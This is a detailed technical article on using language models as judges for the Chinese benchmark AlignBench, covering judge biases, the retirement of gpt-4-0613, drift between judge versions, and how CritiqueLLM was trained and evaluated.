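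Judges agree much less about creative work. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) tested models on marketing ideas and found that changing the judge often changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the judges' rankings and human rankings was typically 0.35 or lower. Some judges consistently favoured particular models from other companies. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, rated Llama 3 405B comparatively highly. Self-preference can affect AlignBench's writing and role-play scores more than its mathematics scores, because writing and role-play are closer to the marketing tasks. Most of the mathematics questions have a checkable answer, which makes them closer to the cybersecurity tasks.

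AlignBench's only protection against favoring GPT-4 is that humans correct the references, which removes GPT-4's errors but probably leaves much of its style. Detailed grading criteria are not enough, since *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2026 finding that judges also favor models from their own family when they grade with rubrics. A judge from another company avoids a preference for GPT-4 but may have its own, as CritiqueLLM does for its own model family. *Creativity Benchmark* recommends using judges from several companies and taking each model's median rank.

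### Position bias and the cost of avoiding it

AlignBench removes position bias between competing models. It gives the judge one response at a time, always after the reference answer, so no model can gain from coming first.

Position bias is still common in pairwise comparison. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses on LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32.0% of the time, and the MiniMax judges changed theirs between 11.7% and 14.7% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared how often 16 judges changed their verdicts on MT-Bench and on the harder JudgeBench. Three judges changed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 0.6 times as often, so harder comparisons do not always make the bias worse.

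Pointwise grading can miss small differences between responses, as Zheng and colleagues warned. This matters more as models improve and more of their responses get the same score, such as an 8.

Pointwise grading needs far fewer judgements for a full leaderboard. But a developer who only wants to know whether a new version of an assistant is better than the last one needs 1,366 judgements with either method, either one grade for each response or two comparisons for each question, one in each order. Counting a win only when the same response wins both comparisons deals with position bias. Direct comparison is therefore the better choice for two strong versions of the same assistant, provided the developer does not need a score that other teams can use.

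### The retirement of gpt-4-0613

All the scores on the original leaderboard depend on gpt-4-0613 as the judge. OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page on 22 April 2026 that it would shut the model down on 23 October, and named gpt-5.6-sol as the substitute. The notice also covers the plain name "gpt-4", so scripts that request the judge by that name will fail too. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns, so it has almost certainly gone from the standard service, although OpenAI sometimes offers customers dedicated capacity for retired models.

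Developers can no longer put a new model on the original scale just by running the original procedure. Switching to another OpenAI model solves this only temporarily. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a collection of Chinese preference data, used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as its AlignBench judge, and OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 14 January 2027. A judge with downloadable weights would last longer, since a laboratory can keep its own copy.

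### Lower scores from GPT-4o

*COIG-P* reran ChatGLM3-6B, one of the models on the original leaderboard, and GPT-4o gave it a much lower total than gpt-4-0613 had.

| Category | gpt-4-0613 as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.55 | 3.00 | −0.55 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.14 | 3.25 | −0.89 |
| Fundamental language ability | 5.75 | 3.81 | −1.94 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 5.29 | 2.86 | −2.43 |
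| Open-ended questions | 6.71 | 4.63 | −2.08 |
| Writing ability | 6.83 | 3.75 | −3.08 |
| Task-oriented role play | 6.28 | 4.20 | −2.08 |
| Professional knowledge | 5.73 | 3.54 | −2.19 |
| **Total** | **4.97** | **3.46** | **−1.51** |

The two columns differ in more than the judge. The model wrote new responses for the second test, and the researchers may have used different settings or a later version of the dataset. Still, the judge is the most likely cause of most of the fall, because the same model should score about the same over 683 questions. The small changes in mathematics and logic also fit this explanation, since a judge has less discretion when a problem has one right answer, and scores near the bottom of the scale have less room to fall.

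Combining the two sets of scores would lead to false conclusions. GPT-4o scored 6.93 with itself as the judge, while the older gpt-4-0613 had scored 7.53 on the original leaderboard. A reader comparing these scores might conclude that OpenAI's newer model was worse at Chinese, but the lower score probably means only that the newer judge was stricter.

### Regrading the same responses

Scoring the same responses with a different judge isolates the judge's effect. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, did this with 11 models' responses, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most models' scores fell. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.91 on one measure but at only 0.66 on another, which covers only the questions that have an answer. The first measure may look more stable partly because the same keyword script scored the unanswerable questions both times.

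In *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research agents, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge ranked the same seven models on 20 tasks, and their rankings correlated at 0.964. If no models tied, the rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), whose workplace tasks come from Chinese originals, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Capable judges consistently placed strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but they ordered the middle differently. Stronger judges were generally stricter, and the paper warns against mixing scores from different judges on one leaderboard.

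A newer judge is not always stricter than its predecessor, however. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score for an item *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

where *z*(*x*) is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, *w* is how much each criterion counts, *b* is general leniency, and *g* converts the result to the scoring scale. An update can change each part separately:

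- A change in *b* raises or lowers all the scores but keeps their order. A developer can convert the old scores to the new scale.
- A change in *w* makes some items swap places, as when a new judge cares less about richness and more about correctness. No conversion formula can repair this, so the developer has to rescore everything.
- If *g* flattens, very different items get the same score. The developer should not use the new judge for that task.

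The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly made the judge more lenient, raising its scores by about a third of a standard deviation. The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was far worse. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals that the old version had placed in the top 30% dropped out of it. But its comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still helped separate good proposals from flawed ones. A developer who checked a new AlignBench judge by reading a few comments could therefore miss the failure in the final scores, so the distribution of scores needs checking too.

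The problem also depended on the task and the prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores, and the same Mistral model could still tell good from bad in code reviews. A judge that works on MT-Bench could therefore fail on AlignBench, or work in one AlignBench category and fail in another.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 judgements on items of known quality before anyone relies on it. For AlignBench, the responses that people rated in the original study would be ideal if the team released those ratings. Liu and colleagues did publish the models' responses with their code, so a developer can have a new judge regrade responses from several of the 17 models and compare the results with the published averages. This links the new scores to the old leaderboard without access to gpt-4-0613. The link will be weaker for individual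 responses than for whole models. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, one conversion formula could correct the average score but removed less than 8% of the scatter between individual proposals.

### How much stronger judges help

Judges in 2026 are better than the small models of a few years earlier, but a newer or larger model is not reliably a better judge. Yang and colleagues tested eight main judges on four datasets and compared one model with the next in its family 18 times. Only two gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before it.

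No judge was best on every test. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with an accuracy of 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 led on PandaLM's broad set of comparisons with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro led on a sample of human votes with 74.2%. In *Reliability without Validity*, the judges' ranks also shift between MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The best judge on the PandaLM data agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.753, below the human ceiling of 0.920. A good general reputation is therefore not enough reason to choose a judge for scoring Chinese writing or role play.

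Asking a judge several times does not help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. On the question about China's neighbours, five judges that relied on the reference would all mark India wrong.

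### The same judge in different languages

Much of the evidence for language models as judges comes from English, and a judge can give different verdicts on the same content in another language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between a judge's verdicts in English and its verdicts on parallel translations. Agreement tended to be higher for European languages, but on one question-answering dataset, kappa for Spanish and German was only between 0.30 and 0.61.

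The paper suggests that the pattern likely arises because judges have seen more training text in European languages and because those languages are closer to English. The second reason would put Chinese at a disadvantage even though Chinese training text is plentiful. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), average agreement across all the languages in that study was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two sets of verdicts. The judges included GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, so the problem was not confined to weak models or models from one country.

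AlignBench avoids some of this by using Chinese for the questions, references and judging prompt. But its scores are not comparable with MT-Bench scores, even when the same model judges both. If an assistant scores a point lower in Chinese than in English, the judge may be scoring the two languages differently.

*When Languages Disagree* (2026) describes a method for training judges to give the same verdict on equivalent content in different languages. The training improved results in all 11 languages, including Chinese, on a test of everyday cause and effect. Taking a vote across the languages without this training was unreliable, and on two tests it did substantially worse than the untrained judge. Having a judge grade translations of a Chinese response and counting the votes is therefore not a reliable way to check a doubtful verdict.

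## How CritiqueLLM was trained

In 2023, Ke and colleagues wanted their own judge model because of the price of commercial services, unstable access to them, and the risk of leaking data. A less immediate benefit is that a laboratory that holds its judge's weights can keep using the judge after OpenAI retires gpt-4-0613.

Other groups had already trained judges, but Ke and colleagues could not apply most of them directly to Chinese, because these were versions of Meta's LLaMA models fine-tuned on judgements in English. One of them, Auto-J, otherwise did much of what CritiqueLLM was meant to do. Li's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* describes Auto-J as a 13-billion-parameter model that can grade one response or compare two, and explains its verdicts in structured prose.

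Ke and colleagues traced the overly general critiques of such judges to their training data, which came from simply asking GPT-4 for a judgement.

An example from the first version of the CritiqueLLM paper shows what a general critique looks like. The question is how a product manager can persuade a customer to accept less when the programmers say the request is too complex to build. The reference answer advises finding out whether the obstacle is technical difficulty, resources or time, then splitting the request into small modules that the team can replace with something similar or deliver one by one. The judged response advises talking to both sides, explaining the limits, proposing possible solutions and agreeing on a plan. GPT-4 called this response "very detailed and relevant" and gave it 9 out of 10. CritiqueLLM gave it 6 because the response didn't explain how to split up the request.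 The human rating was 3 out of 5.

GPT-4's praise would fit almost any sensible advice, even though GPT-4 was given the reference answer. A reference therefore does not guarantee a specific critique. This matters because the training method, Eval-Instruct, starts with critiques that GPT-4 writes using a reference.

### Questions, responses and references

In the published version, the questions cover ten types of task. ChatGPT expanded a starting set of questions into a much larger one, which the team then filtered. The first version, which used AlignBench's eight categories, describes how many questions survived each step:

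1. The team collected 706 publicly available questions and sorted them into the categories by hand.
2. ChatGPT wrote about 260,000 new questions, using some of the originals as examples.
3. Two measures of word overlap removed questions that resembled the originals or one another, which left 4,223.
4. ChatGPT scored these for quality and difficulty, and the team kept 3,351.
5. The team balanced the categories and ended with 1,000.

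The similarity filter removed more than 98% of the questions ChatGPT wrote, so most of them were probably close variations on a few themes. ChatGPT was told to use complete sentences, vary the tone and choose tasks that a language model can carry out, so its questions are likely to be tidier than what people type into a chat service. AlignBench's own questions are also tidier.

Ten models then answered the questions. Ke and colleagues wanted responses of very different quality, because a judge trained only on good responses would not learn to recognize bad ones. In the first version, the models range from GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot to small open models such as MOSS and Chinese-Llama2-7B-Chat. GPT-4, ChatGLM, SparkDesk and Chinese-Llama2-7B-Chat also supplied responses for AlignBench's human study, on which the team tested CritiqueLLM. The team checked that no training question appeared in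 the test set, but CritiqueLLM was trained on responses from most of the models it would judge in the test.

The expanded questions had no reference answers, so Ke and colleagues used GPT-4's answers after checking them by hand, and called them pseudo-references. This is close to how AlignBench got its references, and it has the same weakness, because GPT-4 grades responses against references based on its own answers. GPT-4 was also one of the ten models in the first version, so some of the responses it graded probably resembled the reference closely.

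GPT-4 graded each response against its pseudo-reference, commenting on separate dimensions as it does in AlignBench. The team began with reference-based grading because, without a reference, most of GPT-4's scores fell near the top or bottom of the scale, which made it hard to tell middling responses apart. Adding detailed criteria to the prompt did not solve the problem.

### Two paths to the same comparison

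These referenced grades cover only one of the four settings in which CritiqueLLM was meant to work. To get training examples for the other three, the team had GPT-4 rewrite its critiques using two transformations:

- **Pointwise to pairwise:** GPT-4 turns its separate critiques of two responses into a comparison.
- **Referenced to reference-free:** GPT-4 rewrites a critique so that a reader cannot tell that there was a reference answer. It has to keep the other details, and may change the score or verdict only if it finds an error serious enough to affect the result.

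The team applied the transformations in both orders. Path 1 combines the referenced grades into a referenced comparison and then removes the reference. Path 2 removes the reference from each grade and then combines the two grades into a comparison. Both paths end with a reference-free comparison, and each produces another of the missing settings as its intermediate step.

For example, suppose the product manager's question gets the response described above, A, and a second response, B, which proposes delivering the two most urgent features first and postponing the rest. Suppose also that GPT-4 gives A a 6 and B an 8 in its referenced critiques, because B splits up the request as the reference answer does and A does not.

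On Path 1, GPT-4 first writes that B wins because, like the reference answer, it breaks the request into parts that the programmers can build. It then rewrites the comparison without mentioning the reference, saying that B wins because it breaks the request into these parts, while A leaves the manager to work out how.

On Path 2, GPT-4 first rewrites the two critiques separately. A still gets a 6, but the stated reason is now simply that A gives the manager no way to make the request smaller. B still gets an 8. GPT-4 then combines the critiques and again prefers B, so the team keeps the example. If GPT-4 had decided while rewriting that its critique of A was badly wrong and raised A's score to 8, Path 2 might have ended in a tie. The team would then have dropped the example, because it kept only examples where both paths gave the same verdict.

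The paths disagreed in 7.7% of cases. This check catches mistakes GPT-4 makes while rewriting, but not those in the original critiques, because both paths start from them. If a pseudo-reference named Japan as China's neighbour and GPT-4 marked down a response that said India, both paths would probably pass on the same wrong verdict. The check may also remove more close comparisons than clear ones, since a small change in wording is more likely to reverse a narrow preference. The loss is small at 7.7%, but developers most need a good judge for close comparisons.

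The instructions for removing the reference changed between the two versions of the paper. In the first version, GPT-4 could not include any information from the reference. In the published version, it can use specific content from the reference as long as readers cannot tell that one exists. This makes the critiques more specific. For example, a critique for the question about the 600th bead can state that the right colour is yellow and identify the step where the response went wrong.

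The change also has a risk, because CritiqueLLM has to supply such facts itself when it judges without a reference. In its training examples, the judge always seems to have the right answer, because GPT-4 was given a checked one. A much smaller model may learn to state plausible answers just as confidently when it cannot solve the problem. Its critiques would then be specific but wrong, which could mislead a developer more than vague ones would.

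Eval-Instruct also needs many requests to GPT-4. In the scripts Ke and colleagues published, each pair of responses takes seven requests: two for the original grades, two for Path 1 and three for Path 2. If all 6,190 referenced comparisons in the final training set went through every step, they took about 43,000 requests, enough to grade 63 models on AlignBench. A laboratory that tests a new version of its assistant every few days would grade that many within a year. Building the training set also does not expose an unreleased assistant, because the responses in it come from models that are already available.

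### Training one model for all four settings

The published CritiqueLLM is a fine-tuned version of ChatGLM3-6B, an open Zhipu model with about six billion parameters. Its training examples are divided unevenly between the settings:

| Setting | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, with reference | 12,102 |
| Pointwise, reference-free | 12,095 |
| Pairwise, with reference | 6,190 |
| Pairwise, reference-free | 5,428 |
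| **Total** | **35,815** |

About two-thirds of the examples are grades, since two graded responses make only one comparison. There are 12.3% fewer reference-free comparisons than referenced ones, and the 7.7% that failed the check explain most of this gap. Ke and colleagues also included Auto-J's training data.

Training made five passes over the data. The data also included the pairs in swapped order, with the critique changed to match, so a verdict for the first response became a verdict for the second. Each position therefore wins equally often in the training data, which should reduce position bias.

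During training, the model learns to predict GPT-4's critique from the material that a judge would see. Let *u* be that material: the question, one or two responses and, in the referenced settings, the reference answer. Let *c* be the critique, made up of the tokens *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability that the model assigns to the whole critique is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token, given *u* and the tokens before it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, added up over the examples from all four settings:

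*L*(θ) = −Σ log *P*θ(*c* | *u*)

where

log *P*θ(*c* | *u*) = log *P*θ(*c*₁ | *u*) + log *P*θ(*c*₂ | *u*, *c*₁) + … + log *P*θ(*c*ₙ | *u*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁)

The formula here omits the constants that turn sums into averages. It also differs from the one printed in the paper, which has plain probabilities where the logarithms should be. This is almost certainly a slip, since the paper's first version describes the objective in words as maximising the log-likelihood. The formula as printed would hardly train the model. If a model gives each token of a critique a probability of one half, a critique of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ and one of 300 tokens about 10⁻⁹⁰. Both are practically zero, and the longer critique would have almost no influence compared with the shorter one. With logarithms, every token contributes on a comparable scale.

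The training objective rewards CritiqueLLM for reproducing what GPT-4 wrote and does not measure agreement with people. If GPT-4 overrates long responses in the training data, CritiqueLLM learns to do the same.

One of the paper's examples also suggests that CritiqueLLM handles comparisons differently from grades. When it grades a paragraph about loneliness, it scores and discusses each dimension before giving the overall score, but when it compares two responses about whether researchers could give an AI consciousness, it gives the verdict before the comments. Those comments may still be accurate, but they cannot have helped the model reach its verdict.

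### The first version, in three sizes

The November 2023 version had a different subtitle, *Scaling LLM-as-Critic for Effective and Explainable Evaluation of Large Language Model Generation*. In that version, Ke and colleagues asked whether a large enough trained judge could match GPT-4. They fine-tuned ChatGLM2 models with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters, using 8 Nvidia A800 chips for each of the two smaller models and 64 for the largest.

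The earlier version of CritiqueLLM covered only pointwise grading. GPT-4 produced the training data in a two-turn conversation. It first graded a response against a reference, using five score bands similar to AlignBench's, and then rewrote the critique without the reference. The second score could differ from the first by at most one point, which kept GPT-4 from going back to extreme scores. Ke and colleagues trained separate models for referenced and reference-free grading because mixing the two kinds of data made the model worse at both. The published CritiqueLLM is a single model that handles all four settings.

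The training set contained 8,865 graded responses to 972 questions. The validation set, which the team used to choose the best checkpoint, contained 467 responses to 372 questions. Both came from the same pool of 1,000 questions, so at least 344 questions appear in both. The validation set therefore mostly measured how well a model graded new responses to questions it had seen in training. This could have led the team to choose a checkpoint that was slightly worse on new questions, but it does not inflate the test results, because the test questions were separate.

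Larger models agreed better with human ratings. More training data also helped, but the 6B model stopped improving noticeably after about 60% of the data, and the 12B model after about 80%. Ke and colleagues suspected that the quality of the data was limiting further improvement. The published version fits that suspicion, since it describes a more elaborate way of producing critiques and a model of the smallest size. Its subtitle, *Towards an Informative Critique Generation Model for Evaluation of Large Language Model Generation*, no longer mentions scale.

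### What "95% of GPT-4's evaluation ability" measured

CritiqueLLM's best-known figure comes from an early preprint version of the AlignBench paper. Liu and colleagues wrote in the abstract that CritiqueLLM "recovers 95% of GPT-4's evaluation ability", and in the introduction that it recovers over 95%. They did not say which metric they used or how large the model was.

The most likely source is the correlations with human ratings in the first CritiqueLLM paper, which tested the judges on 250 AlignBench questions with responses from eight models. Its term for sample-level correlation is "text-level". The table gives the Pearson correlations for judging with a reference, as AlignBench does, and expresses each as a share of GPT-4's.

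| Judge | Sample-level correlation | Share of GPT-4's | System-level correlation | Share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 100% | 0.995 | 100% |
| CritiqueLLM-66B | 0.591 | 94.0% | 0.989 | 99.4% |
| CritiqueLLM-12B | 0.512 | 81.4% | 0.950 | 95.5% |
| CritiqueLLM-6B | 0.434 | 69.0% | 0.936 | 94.1% |
| ChatGPT | 0.392 | 62.3% | 0.909 | 91.4% |

Ke and colleagues present the 66B model as comparable to GPT-4, but one of its two shares is above 95% and the other is below. The 12B model's system-level share of 95.5% is the closest match and would also fit "over 95%", but it would be odd for Liu and colleagues to highlight the second-best model. Ke and colleagues use almost the same phrase once, saying that the 66B model judging without references reaches above 90% of GPT-4's "evaluation ability in system-level correlations". The 95% is therefore probably also a ratio of correlations,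 more likely at the system level, although the papers do not confirm this.

If so, the claim is much weaker than it sounds. By the same measure, ChatGPT has 91.4% of GPT-4's evaluation ability, even though it was far worse at judging individual responses. A judge can get a high system-level figure largely by telling very strong models from very weak ones, which also applies to GPT-4's own correlation of 0.998. The claim also doesn't mean that CritiqueLLM gave 95% of responses the same score as GPT-4, though a reader might easily take it that way.

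The early version of the AlignBench preprint also included a second leaderboard, in which CritiqueLLM judged all 17 models, and promised public interfaces that would let researchers use CritiqueLLM to score their own models. The final abstract omits the 95% claim, the promise and any mention of CritiqueLLM.

### What the team released

The public model, *CritiqueLLM-6B*, is the smallest one. Tsinghua's Conversational AI group (thu-coai) offers its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which allows others to use and change them, including commercially. The group's code repository links only to this model, so the claim about 95% should not be applied to what a developer can download. The released model also differs from the 6B model in the table above, because the team trained it from a newer base model with different data.

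The repository from Ke and colleagues includes scripts for every step of both paths, code for running CritiqueLLM in all four settings, and code for measuring its agreement with human ratings. A developer can use the model on other kinds of tasks by supplying a file that assigns each task category to a question type, which determines the dimensions the model comments on. The repository has only samples of the training data, so another team following the method would need its own questions and responses, as well as access to an OpenAI model. A newer OpenAI model would write different critiques.

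The repository does not mention a public interface, but for many developers the weights are more useful anyway. Other Chinese companies can use them to score unreleased assistants on their own computers, without sending the responses to Zhipu, a competitor. A service run by Zhipu would have saved developers the cost of running the model.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares four authors with CritiqueLLM, is about critiques meant to help a model improve its response.

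## How well CritiqueLLM judges

Ke and colleagues tested the published CritiqueLLM, which has six billion parameters, on the 3,200 responses that people had rated for AlignBench. They also tested GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview), ChatGPT and seven open models on the same responses. These selected results show the correlation between each judge's grades and the human ratings.

| Judge | Sample-level, with reference | Sample-level, without | System-level, with reference | System-level, without |
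|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 | 0.995 | 0.954 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.474 | 0.302 | 0.972 | 0.863 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 0.450 | 0.170 | 0.984 | 0.717 |
| ChatGPT | 0.443 | 0.292 | 0.955 | 0.778 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 0.373 | 0.255 | 0.901 | 0.772 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.223 | 0.159 | 0.790 | 0.544 |

When reference answers were provided, training raised the sample-level correlation of the base model, ChatGLM3-6B, from 0.223 to 0.555. The new training data seem to have helped more than increasing the model's size. In the first version of the paper, the 6B model reached 0.434 and the 12B model 0.512, though that test had 250 questions and the newer one has 400.

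CritiqueLLM depends on the reference answer more than GPT-4 does. Without it, GPT-4's sample-level correlation falls by 0.106 and CritiqueLLM's by 0.189, about a third of its value. One would expect this from a small model trained on critiques by a judge that was given the answer. But CritiqueLLM with a reference (0.555) does slightly better than GPT-4 without one (0.523), so a laboratory that already has checked answers loses fairly little by using the smaller judge.

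### Good rankings from rough grades

Ke and colleagues call CritiqueLLM comparable to GPT-4 in system-level correlation. With references, the two are equal, and both ranked the eight models in the same order as people did. Without references, each reversed one of the 28 pairs of models. When given references, ChatGPT also reversed one pair, although its sample-level correlation was only 0.443.

GPT-4 is clearly better at judging single responses, so the claim does not extend to them. Averaging grades over many responses removes most of the difference. For example, if GPT-4's grade for a response is typically off by 1.5 points and CritiqueLLM's by 2, and the errors are random, averaging over 400 responses divides the typical error by √400, or 20. The two judges' averages are then off by 0.075 and 0.1 points. Neither error is large enough to reverse the order of models that are several tenths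 of a point apart.

On AlignBench's nine or so law questions, however, an error of 2 points per response leaves the average off by about 0.67 points. Averaging doesn't help a developer who uses individual grades, for instance to find the worst responses or to choose the better of two as training data.

### Comparing two responses

For pairwise comparison, Ke and colleagues gave the judge each pair in both orders. They counted an agreement only if both verdicts matched the human one. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts were the same, whether or not they matched the human one. A judge that chose win, tie or loss at random would be consistent on a third of the pairs and agree with people on a ninth.

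Of the pairs, 1,600 came from AlignBench, with labels derived from human ratings of the individual responses. Another 1,392 came from the test set of Auto-J, the earlier trained judge, and 1,530 from LLMEval, a benchmark with human preferences on 17 types of request. Each table cell gives agreement and then consistency, in per cent, for judging without references.

| Judge | AlignBench | Auto-J test set | LLMEval |
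|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.25 / 84.88 | 62.28 / 86.28 | 50.98 / 84.71 |
| CritiqueLLM | 58.81 / 83.06 | 50.93 / 82.76 | 50.72 / 85.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.88 / 72.25 | 35.20 / 52.66 | 48.04 / 79.02 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 42.50 / 66.00 | 35.13 / 58.19 | 44.77 / 75.82 |
| ChatGPT | 39.56 / 53.94 | 42.74 / 62.43 | 40.07 / 64.58 |
| Auto-J (6B) | 26.00 / 45.38 | 49.43 / 77.23 | 27.58 / 55.56 |

The first two tests favour CritiqueLLM, because the team modelled CritiqueLLM's training tasks mainly on AlignBench and included Auto-J's training data. LLMEval resembles neither, so it is a fairer test of whether the model's skill transfers to new tasks. Surprisingly, CritiqueLLM comes closest to GPT-4 on LLMEval, trailing by four pairs out of 1,530, compared with more than 11 percentage points on the other two tests.

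The gap between CritiqueLLM and GPT-4 closes mainly because GPT-4 does worse on LLMEval, where both judges agree with people on only about half the pairs. Perhaps the pairs are closer in quality or the human verdicts less reliable. Mixtral, which had no special training as a judge, is less than three points behind. LLMEval is therefore weak evidence that CritiqueLLM equals GPT-4, but it does show that CritiqueLLM still works on unfamiliar tasks. By contrast, Auto-J's agreement with people falls from 49.43% on its own test set to 27.58% on LLMEval.

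Much of CritiqueLLM's lead over the weaker judges comes from consistency. Dividing agreement by consistency gives the share of a judge's consistent verdicts that match the human ones. On LLMEval, that share is 59% for CritiqueLLM, 60% for GPT-4, 61% for Mixtral and 62% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's higher figure does not make it the better judge, because its consistent verdicts probably concern easier pairs. Still, the similar figures suggest that training on every pair in both orders accounts for much of this lead. On AlignBench, GPT-4's consistent verdicts are also more accurate than CritiqueLLM's, at 83% against 71%.

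A reference helps here too. It raises CritiqueLLM's agreement on AlignBench from 58.81% to 70.56%, about what GPT-4 achieves without one.

### What the explanations and the cross-check contribute

Ke and colleagues retrained the model without some parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They also had the model write five critiques of each response and combined the results. All four columns are for AlignBench.

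| Version | Grading, with reference (correlation) | Grading, without | Comparison, with reference (agreement) | Comparison, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 | 70.56% | 58.81% |
| No explanations in training | 0.509 | 0.332 | 60.19% | 51.56% |
| No cross-check of the two paths | 0.566 | 0.361 | 66.13% | 57.44% |
| Five critiques combined | 0.573 | 0.384 | 69.13% | 58.44% |

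Removing explanations lowers agreement most for comparisons, by up to ten points. This is surprising because in the paper's example of a comparison, the verdict comes before the comments. Either that example is unusual, or learning to write comments improves the model's verdicts even when the comments come afterwards. The model trained on scores alone still grades better than any of the open models, so most of the improvement in grading comes from learning GPT-4's scores.

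The larger gain is in comparisons with references, even though the cross-check filters only the reference-free ones. Since one model learns all four settings together, cleaner data for one setting may improve its judgments in another. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the result.

Combining five critiques closes about a quarter of the gap to GPT-4 in referenced grading but makes comparisons slightly worse. It also requires 3,415 critiques per model on AlignBench instead of 683. A laboratory that runs CritiqueLLM on its own computers can afford this more easily than one that pays for each call to GPT-4.

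Ke and colleagues also compared the quality of the critiques on 100 pairs of responses. GPT-4 chose the better of two critiques, and people checked and corrected its choices. CritiqueLLM's critiques beat ChatGPT's and were about as good as GPT-4's. They also beat those of a second CritiqueLLM, trained on judgements that GPT-4 wrote directly for each setting. This last result is the most direct evidence that Eval-Instruct makes critiques more informative. The evidence would be stronger if people had picked the better critique before seeing GPT-4's choice, especially because CritiqueLLM learned to write critiques from GPT-4.

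### Using the critiques to revise answers

To test whether the critiques work as feedback, Ke and colleagues had ChatGPT answer AlignBench questions, gave it a critique written without a reference answer, and asked it to revise. GPT-4 then graded the original and revised responses using the reference answer. The published averages are consistent with a sample of 200 questions, divided as shown in the second column.

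| Category | Questions | Original | ChatGPT's critiques | GPT-4's critiques | CritiqueLLM's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 22 | 5.318 | 5.045 | 4.455 | 5.136 |
| Mathematics | 25 | 6.160 | 5.760 | 6.200 | 6.000 |
| Fundamental language ability | 29 | 6.310 | 6.276 | 6.897 | 6.414 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 16 | 6.000 | 6.063 | 6.563 | 5.315 |
| Open-ended questions | 21 | 7.000 | 6.762 | 7.190 | 7.381 |
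| Writing ability | 26 | 7.154 | 6.885 | 7.077 | 7.192 |
| Task-oriented role play | 27 | 7.260 | 7.000 | 7.111 | 7.407 |
| Professional knowledge | 34 | 5.824 | 6.353 | 6.588 | 6.765 |
| **Overall** | **200** | **6.385** | **6.300** | **6.545** | **6.530** |

CritiqueLLM's critiques raised the overall score of ChatGPT's responses by 0.145, nearly as much as GPT-4's critiques did, while ChatGPT's own critiques lowered it. All of CritiqueLLM's gain came from professional knowledge. The 34 responses in that category gained about 32 points in total, more than the 29 points gained across all 200 responses. ChatGPT's own critiques also helped in that category.

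The overall score also counts every question equally, whereas AlignBench gives half the weight to mathematics and logic. With AlignBench's weights, neither judge's critiques raise the overall score. The original responses score 6.17, those revised with CritiqueLLM's critiques score 6.16, and those revised with GPT-4's score 6.12.

CritiqueLLM's critiques lowered the scores for logic, mathematics and Chinese understanding. Ke and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found misleading comments on the reasoning in ChatGPT's responses. On the question about the 600th bead, for example, a critique might wrongly claim that dividing 600 by 9 leaves a remainder of 5, and ChatGPT might then change a correct "yellow" to "green". GPT-4's critiques lowered the logic score far more, so large judges have this problem too. Chinese understanding had 16 questions, so two badly spoiled responses could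 account for its large drop.

No person rated the revised responses. CritiqueLLM learned how to judge responses from GPT-4, so revisions based on its critiques may raise GPT-4's scores more than they satisfy users. Ke and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and add that strong models are hard to improve this way, while weak ones have trouble following the critiques. The method is therefore useful for a fairly narrow range of assistants, and most current ones are probably too strong to benefit.

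### A judge built from ChatGLM

Ke and colleagues acknowledge that CritiqueLLM has a self-preference bias but do not measure it. Three of the eight models in their main test were versions of ChatGLM, the family from which they built the judge. When given reference answers, CritiqueLLM ranked all eight models in the same order as the human raters did, so any such bias was too small to raise a ChatGLM model's rank. It could still have raised those models' scores by a few tenths of a point, which the team could have checked against the human ratings.

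The CritiqueLLM paper advises developers to use several judges with different base models, including CritiqueLLM. This is sensible for a company comparing its assistant with ChatGLM, but different base models are not enough to make judges independent. CritiqueLLM, Auto-J and GPT-4 have different bases, yet CritiqueLLM and Auto-J both learned their standards from GPT-4's judgements. A developer who wants an independent second opinion needs a judge that learned from people or from a model other than GPT-4.

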